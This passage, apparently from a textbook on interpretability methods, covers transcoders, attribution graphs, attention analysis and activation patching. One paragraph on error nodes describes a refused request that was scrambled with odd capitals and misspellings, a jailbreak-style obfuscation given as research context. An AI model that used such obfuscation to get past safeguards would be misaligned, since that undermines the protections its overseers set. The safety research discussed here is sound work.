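The dot product is the same for every prompt, so only $f_s$ depends on the prompt. If $f_s$ is 3 and the dot product is 0.4, the contribution is 1.2. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used the same construction on GPT-2 small in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, and their feature circuits for the John and Mary task closely matched the known circuit of attention heads.

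Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They could interpret 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

One transcoder per layer still leaves a lot of repetition. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features when a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". To collapse such chains, these Anthropic researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

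$$f^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, z^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss sums the reconstruction errors of all layers and adds a penalty on activity, so the researcher has to train every layer together. With a CLT, the seven Copenhagen steps became features in layer 1. In two graphs for another analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

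The shorter path could also be misleading. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph left out this reinforcement, so it is wrong about the mechanism if the model does work that way.

The methods differ in what a researcher must collect before analysing any prompt:

| Unit | Activations needed for training |
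|---|---|
| Neurons | None |
| SAE features | Activations at the chosen place in the model |
| Transcoder features | Inputs and outputs of one MLP |
| CLT features | Inputs and outputs of every MLP, for the same tokens |

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. The stored activations took up about 20 terabytes, or about 4 after compression, and training took 17 hours on eight H100s. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 H100 hours to train a CLT for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,844 for the 9-billion-parameter one. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained on about 16 billion tokens.

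Most of the computing resources a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs go to its decoders. A 36-layer model needs 666 decoder matrices for a CLT, compared with 36 for per-layer transcoders. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 32,768 features per layer for Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. Its decoders hold about 89 billion weights, roughly 11 times as many as the model itself.

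### Building an attribution graph

With a trained transcoder of either kind, a researcher can draw an attribution graph for a prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record every MLP's input and output, the attention patterns and the normalisation scales.
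2. Pass the recorded inputs through the transcoder to find the active features. Anthropic's CLTs had roughly a hundred or more per token.
3. Subtract each reconstructed MLP output from the real one. The remainder, $m - \hat{m}$, becomes an error node at that layer and position.
4. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their recorded values, so that the input to every feature is a linear function of the earlier nodes.
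5. Run a backward pass from each output token and each feature to measure how much every earlier node contributed to it.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
7. Label the remaining features, group similar ones, and test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

The weight of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d_s^{\ell}$$

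This extends the earlier formula $f_s(d_s \cdot e_t)$. It sums over layers because a CLT feature has a separate decoder vector $d_s^{\ell}$ for each layer it writes to. $J_{\ell}$ is the fixed linear map from a change in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ to the resulting change where $t$ reads, which may be at another token because the map includes the frozen attention heads. The graph treats the attention patterns as fixed and doesn't explain them.

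Suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives +3.0 from a Texas feature, +1.5 from a "capital" feature, −0.5 from an unrelated feature and +1.0 from an error node. Its total input is 5.0. To prune the graph, the researcher ignores the signs and converts each edge to a share of the total size, which is 6.0. Texas then has 50%, "capital" 25%, the unrelated feature 8% and the error node 17%. If $P$ is the matrix of all these shares, then

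$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and all but one edge in 500.

In one of their examples, their 18-layer research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the matching initial in the right position, and these promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of the words in the real model, the features for its initial weakened.

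### How accurate the graphs are

In their strictest test, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the output of its largest CLT, without any error correction. The modified model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

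The attribution graph comes from a corrected version that includes the error nodes. This version reproduces the original output exactly on its own prompt because the error nodes supply everything the transcoder missed, so the exact match is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that these corrections are specific to one input, so the match holds only for that input.

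A more useful question is how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The researchers use two scores for this. The completeness score is the share of input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens. (This completeness score involves no ablation, and higher is better, unlike the completeness measure for circuits, where 0 is ideal.)

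If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each step in a chain from a token to a feature to the output, completeness is 0.80, but replacement is only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adding a second feature to the chain would leave completeness at 0.80 and lower replacement to 0.51. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph from per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37, probably because its paths were longer.

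Those figures measure how much the graph explains. The researchers also checked whether its edges predict the effects of interventions in the real model. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and measured the change in later features. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The estimates are accurate enough to help choose which connections to test, but not to replace the tests.

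They also made the same change in the original model and in its graph version, and compared the responses layer by layer. One layer after the change, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The error then grew quickly with each layer. The direction worsened only gradually, but the size of the response could become badly wrong, and larger CLTs were worse at matching it. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation scales cause the mismatch, because the real model rescales its stream after a change and the graph version can't.

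The graphs' broad claims hold up better than you might expect from these numbers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the ones digit changed. But some of this agreement is built in, because freezing attention almost guarantees that the direct effect of one feature on the next will match the graph. Only the effects further along are a real test. The researchers also had to set features to negative values in many experiments to get a clear change, and they typically chose the layer where the effect was largest.

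### Error nodes

An error node feeds into later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In most of the Anthropic examples, enough paths avoided the error nodes to give a useful account. In one exception, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that searches for passwords, using odd capitals and misspellings to scramble the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features related to refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

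Ameisen and colleagues think this is unsurprising, because the CLT's training data contained little text like that. But attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text, so the graphs may be least informative on the prompts that safety researchers most want to explain.

SAE circuits have the same problem. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a study whose interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part depended on nodes that people couldn't interpret.

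Better training has reduced the errors without eliminating them. Zhuo and colleagues set one limit on the number of active features across all layers, so that the split between layers could be learned in training. Their CLT left about 27% of the variance in Qwen3-8B-Base's MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32% for the JumpReLU method, which used more active features. The middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. With an equal limit for every layer, more than 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 went unexplained, and the shared limit lowered that by less than two percentage points. Attribution graphs built with their CLT also had higher completeness and replacement scores than graphs from the alternatives.

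Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which matters when the absence of a feature explains the behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people suppress a "can't answer" feature. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, a researcher needs to know why that feature was off, but the default graph doesn't include it. The Anthropic team found such inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

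### Choosing between neurons and learned features

Neurons are the model's own units, so analyzing them requires no additional training and introduces no reconstruction error. A researcher can also follow them through a model's training, whereas a set of learned features is fitted to one version of the model and may need retraining for the next.

The argument for learned features is that people can understand them more easily. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder scored much better than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's team set all neurons below some activation threshold to zero and didn't try the simpler option of running the same tracing method on ordinary neurons. That is a fair objection to the comparison of graphs, but it doesn't show that neurons are easy to interpret. Neither does Arora and colleagues'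 finding that a few neurons can be enough to control a behaviour, and they accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

Learned features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs divided concepts even more finely. The researchers therefore grouped related features by hand, much as Arora and colleagues grouped neurons, so both final diagrams depend on human judgement about what belongs together.

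Neurons now look like the better default for locating where a behaviour happens, at least on simple tasks. Learned features are more useful for suggesting explanations of unfamiliar behaviour, if there are few error nodes and someone tests the explanation in the original model. Agreement between the two methods, as on the Dallas question, is better evidence than either result alone.

### Open tools

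Researchers can do all of this on open models with free software. The *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) builds attribution graphs, displays them and lets users change features. It works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.

The library doesn't train transcoders, so it depends on sets already trained. At release, these included per-layer transcoders for Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and CLTs for the Gemma and Llama models. Gemma-2 2B runs on a free Google Colab machine. Users can also get graphs for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B on the website Neuronpedia without programming.

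Hanna and colleagues used the library to find the Texas step in Gemma-2 2B as well. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their usual strength. The model's top answer changed from "Austin", at 44%, to "Sacramento", at 30%.

Other groups have filled some of the gaps. Anthropic had kept its software for training CLTs private, so Draye and colleagues released their own, and they report replacement scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Zhuo and colleagues published the weights of their Qwen CLT. Yang, Xiong and colleagues extended the method to images in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026) by training a transcoder for every MLP layer of Gemma-3-4B on a mixture of text and pictures. Arora and colleagues released code for tracing neurons, which needs no trained features. All these tools need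 the model's internal activations and gradients, so an outside researcher can't use them on a model that returns only text.

### Router choices in mixture-of-experts models

Many large models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

$$m = \sum_{k \in S(z)} r_k(z)\, E_k(z)$$

where $S(z)$ is the set of experts the router picked, $E_k(z)$ is the output of expert $k$, and $r_k(z)$ is the weight the router gives it. Recording the hidden activations is no longer enough. A neuron with an activation of 2 adds 1.4 times its output column if the router's weight is 0.7, but only 0.2 times if the weight is 0.1. Neurons in experts that the router skipped have no activation at all, which is different from having an activation of zero.

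Router choices can also be part of the mechanism, since an earlier component might affect the answer by causing the router to pick a different expert. If the researcher freezes the router while computing gradients, that effect disappears from the graph, just as effects on attention patterns disappear when those patterns are frozen. A transcoder trained on the whole layer's input and output also reproduces the combined result without recording which expert produced it.

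Arora and colleagues suggest that routing in mixture-of-experts models might help interpretability, because it forces the model to use only a fraction of its neurons on each token. They did not test this on any mixture-of-experts model, and the transcoders that come with circuit-tracer for Qwen-3 cover only the Qwen-3 models without experts.

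## Attention patterns, and the queries and keys behind them

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. This works well when the interesting computation happens in the MLPs, but on many prompts the answer depends on which earlier token a head attends to.

### Where a head attends, what it moves and why

A head's pattern $A$ shows where it attends. What it moves from position $j$ to position $i$ depends on two weight matrices as well:

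$$A_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j$$

Researchers call the product $W_O W_V$ the head's output-value circuit, or OV circuit. Why the head attends to $j$ is a separate question, and the answer lies in the score it computes before the softmax:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} = \frac{z_i^\top W_{QK}\, z_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

$W_{QK}$ is the query-key circuit, or QK circuit. The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in $z_i$ when $z_j$ stays fixed, and linear in $z_j$ when $z_i$ stays fixed. If each vector is a sum of two parts, the score is therefore a sum of four terms:

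$$(a+b)^\top W_{QK}\,(c+d) = a^\top W_{QK}\,c + a^\top W_{QK}\,d + b^\top W_{QK}\,c + b^\top W_{QK}\,d$$

Suppose these terms are 3.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.7. Nearly all of the score then comes from the interaction between $a$ and $c$. That 3.0 depends on both parts, since removing either one removes the whole term. In direct logit attribution, by contrast, each component has its own contribution.

Anyone with the queries and keys can compute the pattern, but the pattern isn't enough to recover the scores. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged, so the weights reveal only differences:

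$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

If two attention weights are 0.6 and 0.2, their scores differ by about 1.1, but the scores themselves could be 2.1 and 1.0, or 9.1 and 8.0. Queries and keys are also limited, because they don't show which earlier components wrote the information that matched. To find that out, a researcher needs the separate parts of the residual stream and the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$.

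### Whether attention weights explain predictions

People read attention weights as explanations before circuit analysis of language models existed. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), the weights were appealing because they form an explicit map from token to token, unlike the hidden states of older recurrent networks, and because early studies found heads that seemed to follow grammatical relations.

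Jain and Wallace objected to treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). In recurrent models with an attention layer, they found that the weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a model's weights aren't arbitrary just because other weights would have worked. When they used attention weights to guide a simpler model, weights from normal training helped more than weights trained to differ from them.

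The OV formula shows why both sides are partly right. The pattern is part of the computation, so changing it can change the answer. But a weight of 0.9 on a position whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, and shifting weight between two positions with identical values has no effect. A token's position may also hold information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, so a head that attends to a word isn't always reading that word's meaning. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that ablation must then test. That seems right, because a pattern is direct evidence of where a head read from but only weak evidence of why the model gave its answer.

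### Induction heads

The best-understood example of heads working together is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism with two heads in different layers.

The prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" should continue with "Sally". A "previous token head" copies information about each token to the next position, so the residual stream at "Sally" records that "Aunt" came just before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second "Aunt" matches keys at positions that follow an "Aunt". The head therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies that name to the output.

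The induction head's attention pattern would show only the last step, from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". It would not show the first head's contribution, because that head acts through the keys.

To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues used repeated sequences of random tokens, where learned associations between words can't help. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the models' ability to use earlier context appeared at the same time. The evidence that induction heads cause most of that ability is strong for small models without MLPs but mainly correlational for large models.

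### What graphs with fixed patterns miss

Ameisen and colleagues' attribution graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku had direct edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit. The graph correctly shows that the model's "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but it leaves out the match on "Aunt", which is the whole mechanism. The researchers conceded that this omission could count as a regression, since older methods had already explained induction.

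The result was similar for a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B and to features on the tokens after it, but didn't show how the model chose 1945. The researchers found three "correct answer" features by hand, and interventions showed that these were important. The graph couldn't show how these features affected where the model attended.

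The same omission can make a word look irrelevant. In their graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" had very little influence on the completion "DAG". The researchers suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph can't show.

### Query-key attributions and head loadings

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover both the reasons for each pattern and the heads behind each edge. They start by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each stream vector becomes a sum of features, a constant and an error:

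$$z_i = \sum_m f_{i,m}\, d_m + c + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $f_{i,m}$ is the activation of feature $m$ at position $i$, and $d_m$ is that feature's direction, after adjusting for normalisation. Substituting this into the score on both sides, and leaving out the fixed scaling, gives

$$s_{ij} \propto \sum_{m}\sum_{n} f_{i,m}\, f_{j,n}\,\left(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\right) + \text{terms with } c \text{ or } \varepsilon$$

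Each term in the double sum, called a query-key attribution, pairs one feature on the query side with one on the key side. These attributions and the remaining terms add up exactly to the score. With 100 active features on each side, a single score in a single head has 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the attributions by size and read the largest.

Explaining a score is useful only if the researcher knows which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, an edge between distant layers can run through any chain of heads in between. If each layer has 12 heads and a chain can also skip layers, there are $13^5$, or 371,293, chains across five layers, and about 138 billion across ten.

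Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head in a chain, and the contribution of head $h$, its head loading, is

$$\text{loading}_h = f_s\, f_t \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

where $s$ is the source feature and $t$ the target, and $A^h_{ts}$ is the head's weight from the target's position to the source's. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but each now has its own number.

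They also tried features for attention outputs and a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers, but both accumulated so much reconstruction error across layers that error nodes dominated the graphs. The version they chose has the usual drawback of SAE features, that an edge through an MLP may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

### The three examples again

For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" to the final token scored it highly both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers then removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the "Sally" position, but only where the selected heads computed their keys. The model predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

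The method also recovered the earlier step. At "Sally", "first name" features on the query side interacted with features on "Aunt" that represent a title before a name, and the heads then copied the information that the previous token was "Aunt". So these heads are more selective than a head that always attends one token back.

The antonym example was the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, which the model completes with "grand". The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features, and the researchers suspected that certain heads turn a meaning into its opposite. They used head loadings to identify a limited set of heads on those edges. When they suppressed the "opposite" features in the queries, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features in the keys had a similar but weaker effect.

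*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) provides related evidence from a model modified to use sparser attention. Features for "large" and "opposite" helped determine where a few heads attended, and those heads' OV circuits transformed the representation of "large" into that of "small".

On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to "correct answer" features in the keys. Part of this preference came from the constant term on the query side, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, and they report that the results supported it. But they couldn't fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes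 hid the inputs from other tokens.

In a fourth case, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. "Concordance heads" attended strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, and "discordance heads" when they didn't. Surprisingly, the model did not seem to work out the colour before comparing it with the question. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The original type of graph would have shown similar "banana" features feeding both answers.

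### Softmax, position and backup heads

Query-key attributions explain a head's attention scores, but the weight on a token also depends on the scores at other positions. If "Sally" scores 3 and the only other token scores 0, the head puts 95% of its weight on "Sally". If the other token also scores 3, "Sally" gets 50%, even though its score and all the attributions behind it are the same. The scores at the other positions are available, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

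Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, take the competition into account. They split $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

The vector $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is its partner on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of their interaction. A candidate cause, or "signal", is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one such direction. The method estimates how much each signal affects the actual attention weight, including its effect through competing tokens. It then removes the top signals until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The method needs the model's weights and a single run of the model, but no trained features.

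On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the average circuit had 154 edges, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method that used a linear approximation to the softmax. In Gemma-2 2B, the number fell from 7,086 to 215. In the same removal test, the smaller circuits still accounted for the chosen attention weights, though that test measures attention, not faithfulness.

The traces also show that one head can do the same job using different signals. When the right name comes second, as "Mary" does in "John and Mary", four heads in GPT-2 small mark it as the second item in a pair, and name mover head L9H9 uses that signal to attend to it. When the right name comes first, L9H9 uses more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive. In the researchers' statistical test, descriptions fit better than chance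 for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

Position is another complication. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the embeddings, but many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The score becomes

$$s_{ij} \propto z_i^\top W_Q^\top R_{i-j}\, W_K\, z_j$$

where the rotation $R_{i-j}$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. The same pair of features can therefore raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. Kamath and colleagues left positional effects for later work, even though they probably matter for induction when several names follow a title. Franco and colleagues instead apply the rotation to the stream vectors, which lets them keep one $W_{QK}$ per head. Anyone working from recorded keys also has to know whether the software saved them before or after the rotation.

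The third difficulty is that other heads compensate. To stop the model from saying "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of its heads. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, much as backup heads take over from the name movers in GPT-2 small.

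### Looking inside the query-key circuit

A simpler way to study queries and keys is to compare cases where they should match with cases where they shouldn't. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, compute

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

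from recorded vectors, then find the main directions of $\Delta C$. This requires no feature training, and finding the directions doesn't require the model's weights.

They applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 3 4B Instruct. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of the first five categories they analysed took up a single direction. Swapping the keys' coordinates in the five-dimensional space these directions span moved attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal. Swapping five random dimensions moved it much less. The first swap didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must use other information too.

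A second task described objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. Heads used the object's place in the order, which took up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took up nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to another box. But part of the scores remained unexplained, and the method finds only distinctions the researcher thought to test.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) raises another problem for feature-based explanations. The features that determine where a head attends may differ from the ones that matter in its output, so searching for one feature that does both can miss the real cause. Experiments at Anthropic by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, reported in *Progress on Attention*, suggest that the two kinds of feature are often linked, though they call the results preliminary.

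Single heads may also be the wrong unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could each use a mixture of heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that can span several heads. One head looked like the standard previous token head. But removing a single part of the query matrix sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head of that layer that had attended strongly to them, so analyzing only the obvious head would have missed most of the effect.

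### How a head's role varies across inputs

A head that selects answers on one prompt may do something else on ordinary text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for checking this, which displays a head's attention patterns over a large collection of text and lets researchers inspect the query and key features behind any pair of tokens. The team released much of the code, with a demonstration for Gemma 3 1B.

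One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also had two unrelated functions, joining the pieces of long words and joining the two tokens of a year such as 1776. The queries, keys and outputs for the three functions formed separate clusters. Even in this clear case, there was no explanation for why the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

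By contrast, none of the text that most activated the multiple-choice head contained a multiple-choice question. The head seemed to match content that the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use it, whether in a quiz, a sentiment label or a dialogue. These settings involved different features, but the head's key matrix mapped related ones close together. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, though they don't have a description precise enough to test on every example.

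A third head shows that an accurate attention pattern can be impossible to understand from the tokens alone. On 185 artificial sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country, the head attended most to the one foreign city 98% of the time. But in a real text about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had copied Zambia-related information from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

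Luger and colleagues also say they know of no confirmed case of one attention feature hidden across several heads in a real large language model. This is in slight tension with the result from Bushnaq and colleagues, whose model was small and whose example had one head that was easy to interpret by itself. How often the problem occurs in large models is still unknown.

### Layers without an attention pattern

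Some newer models replace many of their softmax attention layers with linear attention, which is cheaper on long texts. Such a layer keeps a running matrix. In the simplest version, as *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) defines it,

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

where $S_t$ is the state after token $t$. There is no pattern to record, but expanding the sum gives something close to one:

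$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} (k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j$$

The factor $k_j \cdot q_t$ serves as an attention weight, but these factors can be negative and needn't sum to one. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that without the softmax, the layer also loses its sharp focus on a few tokens, and stored items interfere with one another.

Gated DeltaNet, a version that *HydraHead* (2026) describes as already in use in industrial models, reduces this interference by erasing old content. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives its update as

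$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

Here $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state survives, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the new token overwrites what was stored under a similar key. The influence of token $j$ on token $t$ now depends on every key and gate in between:

$$w_{tj} = \beta_j \left(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \alpha_m\right) k_j^\top \left(I - \beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top\right)\cdots\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) q_t$$

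A researcher can compute this from the recorded queries, keys and both gates, but not from the final state alone, because it has already mixed all the tokens together.

Hybrid models keep some softmax layers because purely linear models are worse at retrieving details from long texts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers construct the query and softmax attention then performs the lookup. Studying only the softmax layers would therefore show which token the model retrieved but not why, because the query is constructed in layers that have no attention pattern.

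Other designs keep the softmax and shrink the stored keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, with four heads to a set in Llama 3.1 8B. Each head still has its own queries and attention pattern, but editing a stored key changes the scores of all four heads. To test one head alone, a researcher has to change the key only within that head's calculation.

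DeepSeek's latent attention goes further and stores one short vector per token, from which each head computes its keys and values:

$$r_j = W_D z_j, \qquad k_j^h = W_{UK}^h\, r_j, \qquad v_j^h = W_{UV}^h\, r_j$$

A small extra key handles position, but the main part of the score is still bilinear in the two stream vectors, so query-key attribution can work in the same way. However, a researcher needs the matrix $W_{UK}^h$ to turn the stored vector $r_j$ into a key, and $W_{UV}^h$ to turn it into a value. Replacing $r_j$ changes both where the heads attend and what they move, so an experiment that edits only $r_j$ can't separate the two effects.

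## Changing activations and computing gradients to test a circuit

Recordings of a run show which activations occurred together, but not which ones the answer depended on. Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 small is active whenever the model answers "Mary" and silent whenever it answers "John". The neuron might help produce the answer, or it might be a by-product, if an earlier head writes the name to the residual stream and later layers read it from there without using the neuron. The recordings would look the same in both cases. Setting the neuron to its value from a "John" prompt during a "Mary" run can distinguish them, because the answer can change only if something later depends on the neuron.

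To support a causal claim about a circuit, researchers therefore need write access, meaning software that can overwrite a chosen activation partway through a run and then recompute everything after it.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another prompt, usually one that differs in a single detail. If $x$ is the John and Mary prompt, the contrasting prompt $x'$ could be the same text with the second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Both prompts have 15 tokens, so each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

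The researcher can corrupt the original run or restore the contrasting one:

$$\text{corrupting effect} = m\big(x \mid v \leftarrow v(x')\big) - m(x)$$

$$\text{restoring effect} = m\big(x' \mid v \leftarrow v(x)\big) - m(x')$$

Here $m$ is the log-odds of "Mary" over "John", and the arrow marks the activation $v$ that the researcher overwrites. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the restoring effect by the full gap, $m(x) - m(x')$, so that 1 means complete recovery. Suppose the log-odds are 3.3 on the original prompt and −3.1 on the contrasting one, and restoring one head raises the latter to −1.5. That head recovers 1.6 of the 6.4 gap, or 25%.

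A head that looks unimportant when it is corrupted may matter when it is restored, and vice versa. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

### Path patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect through every later route at once. To test a single edge, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which limits the change to the direct route from a sending head to a chosen receiver, such as another head's query:

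1. Run the model on both prompts and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the contrasting prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalisation recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would now have.
4. Run the original prompt once more, overwriting only the receiver with that value, and measure the log-odds.

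Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route that passes through them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so testing all 144 heads as senders to one receiver can take more than 57,000 runs.

### The 26 heads, traced back from the logits

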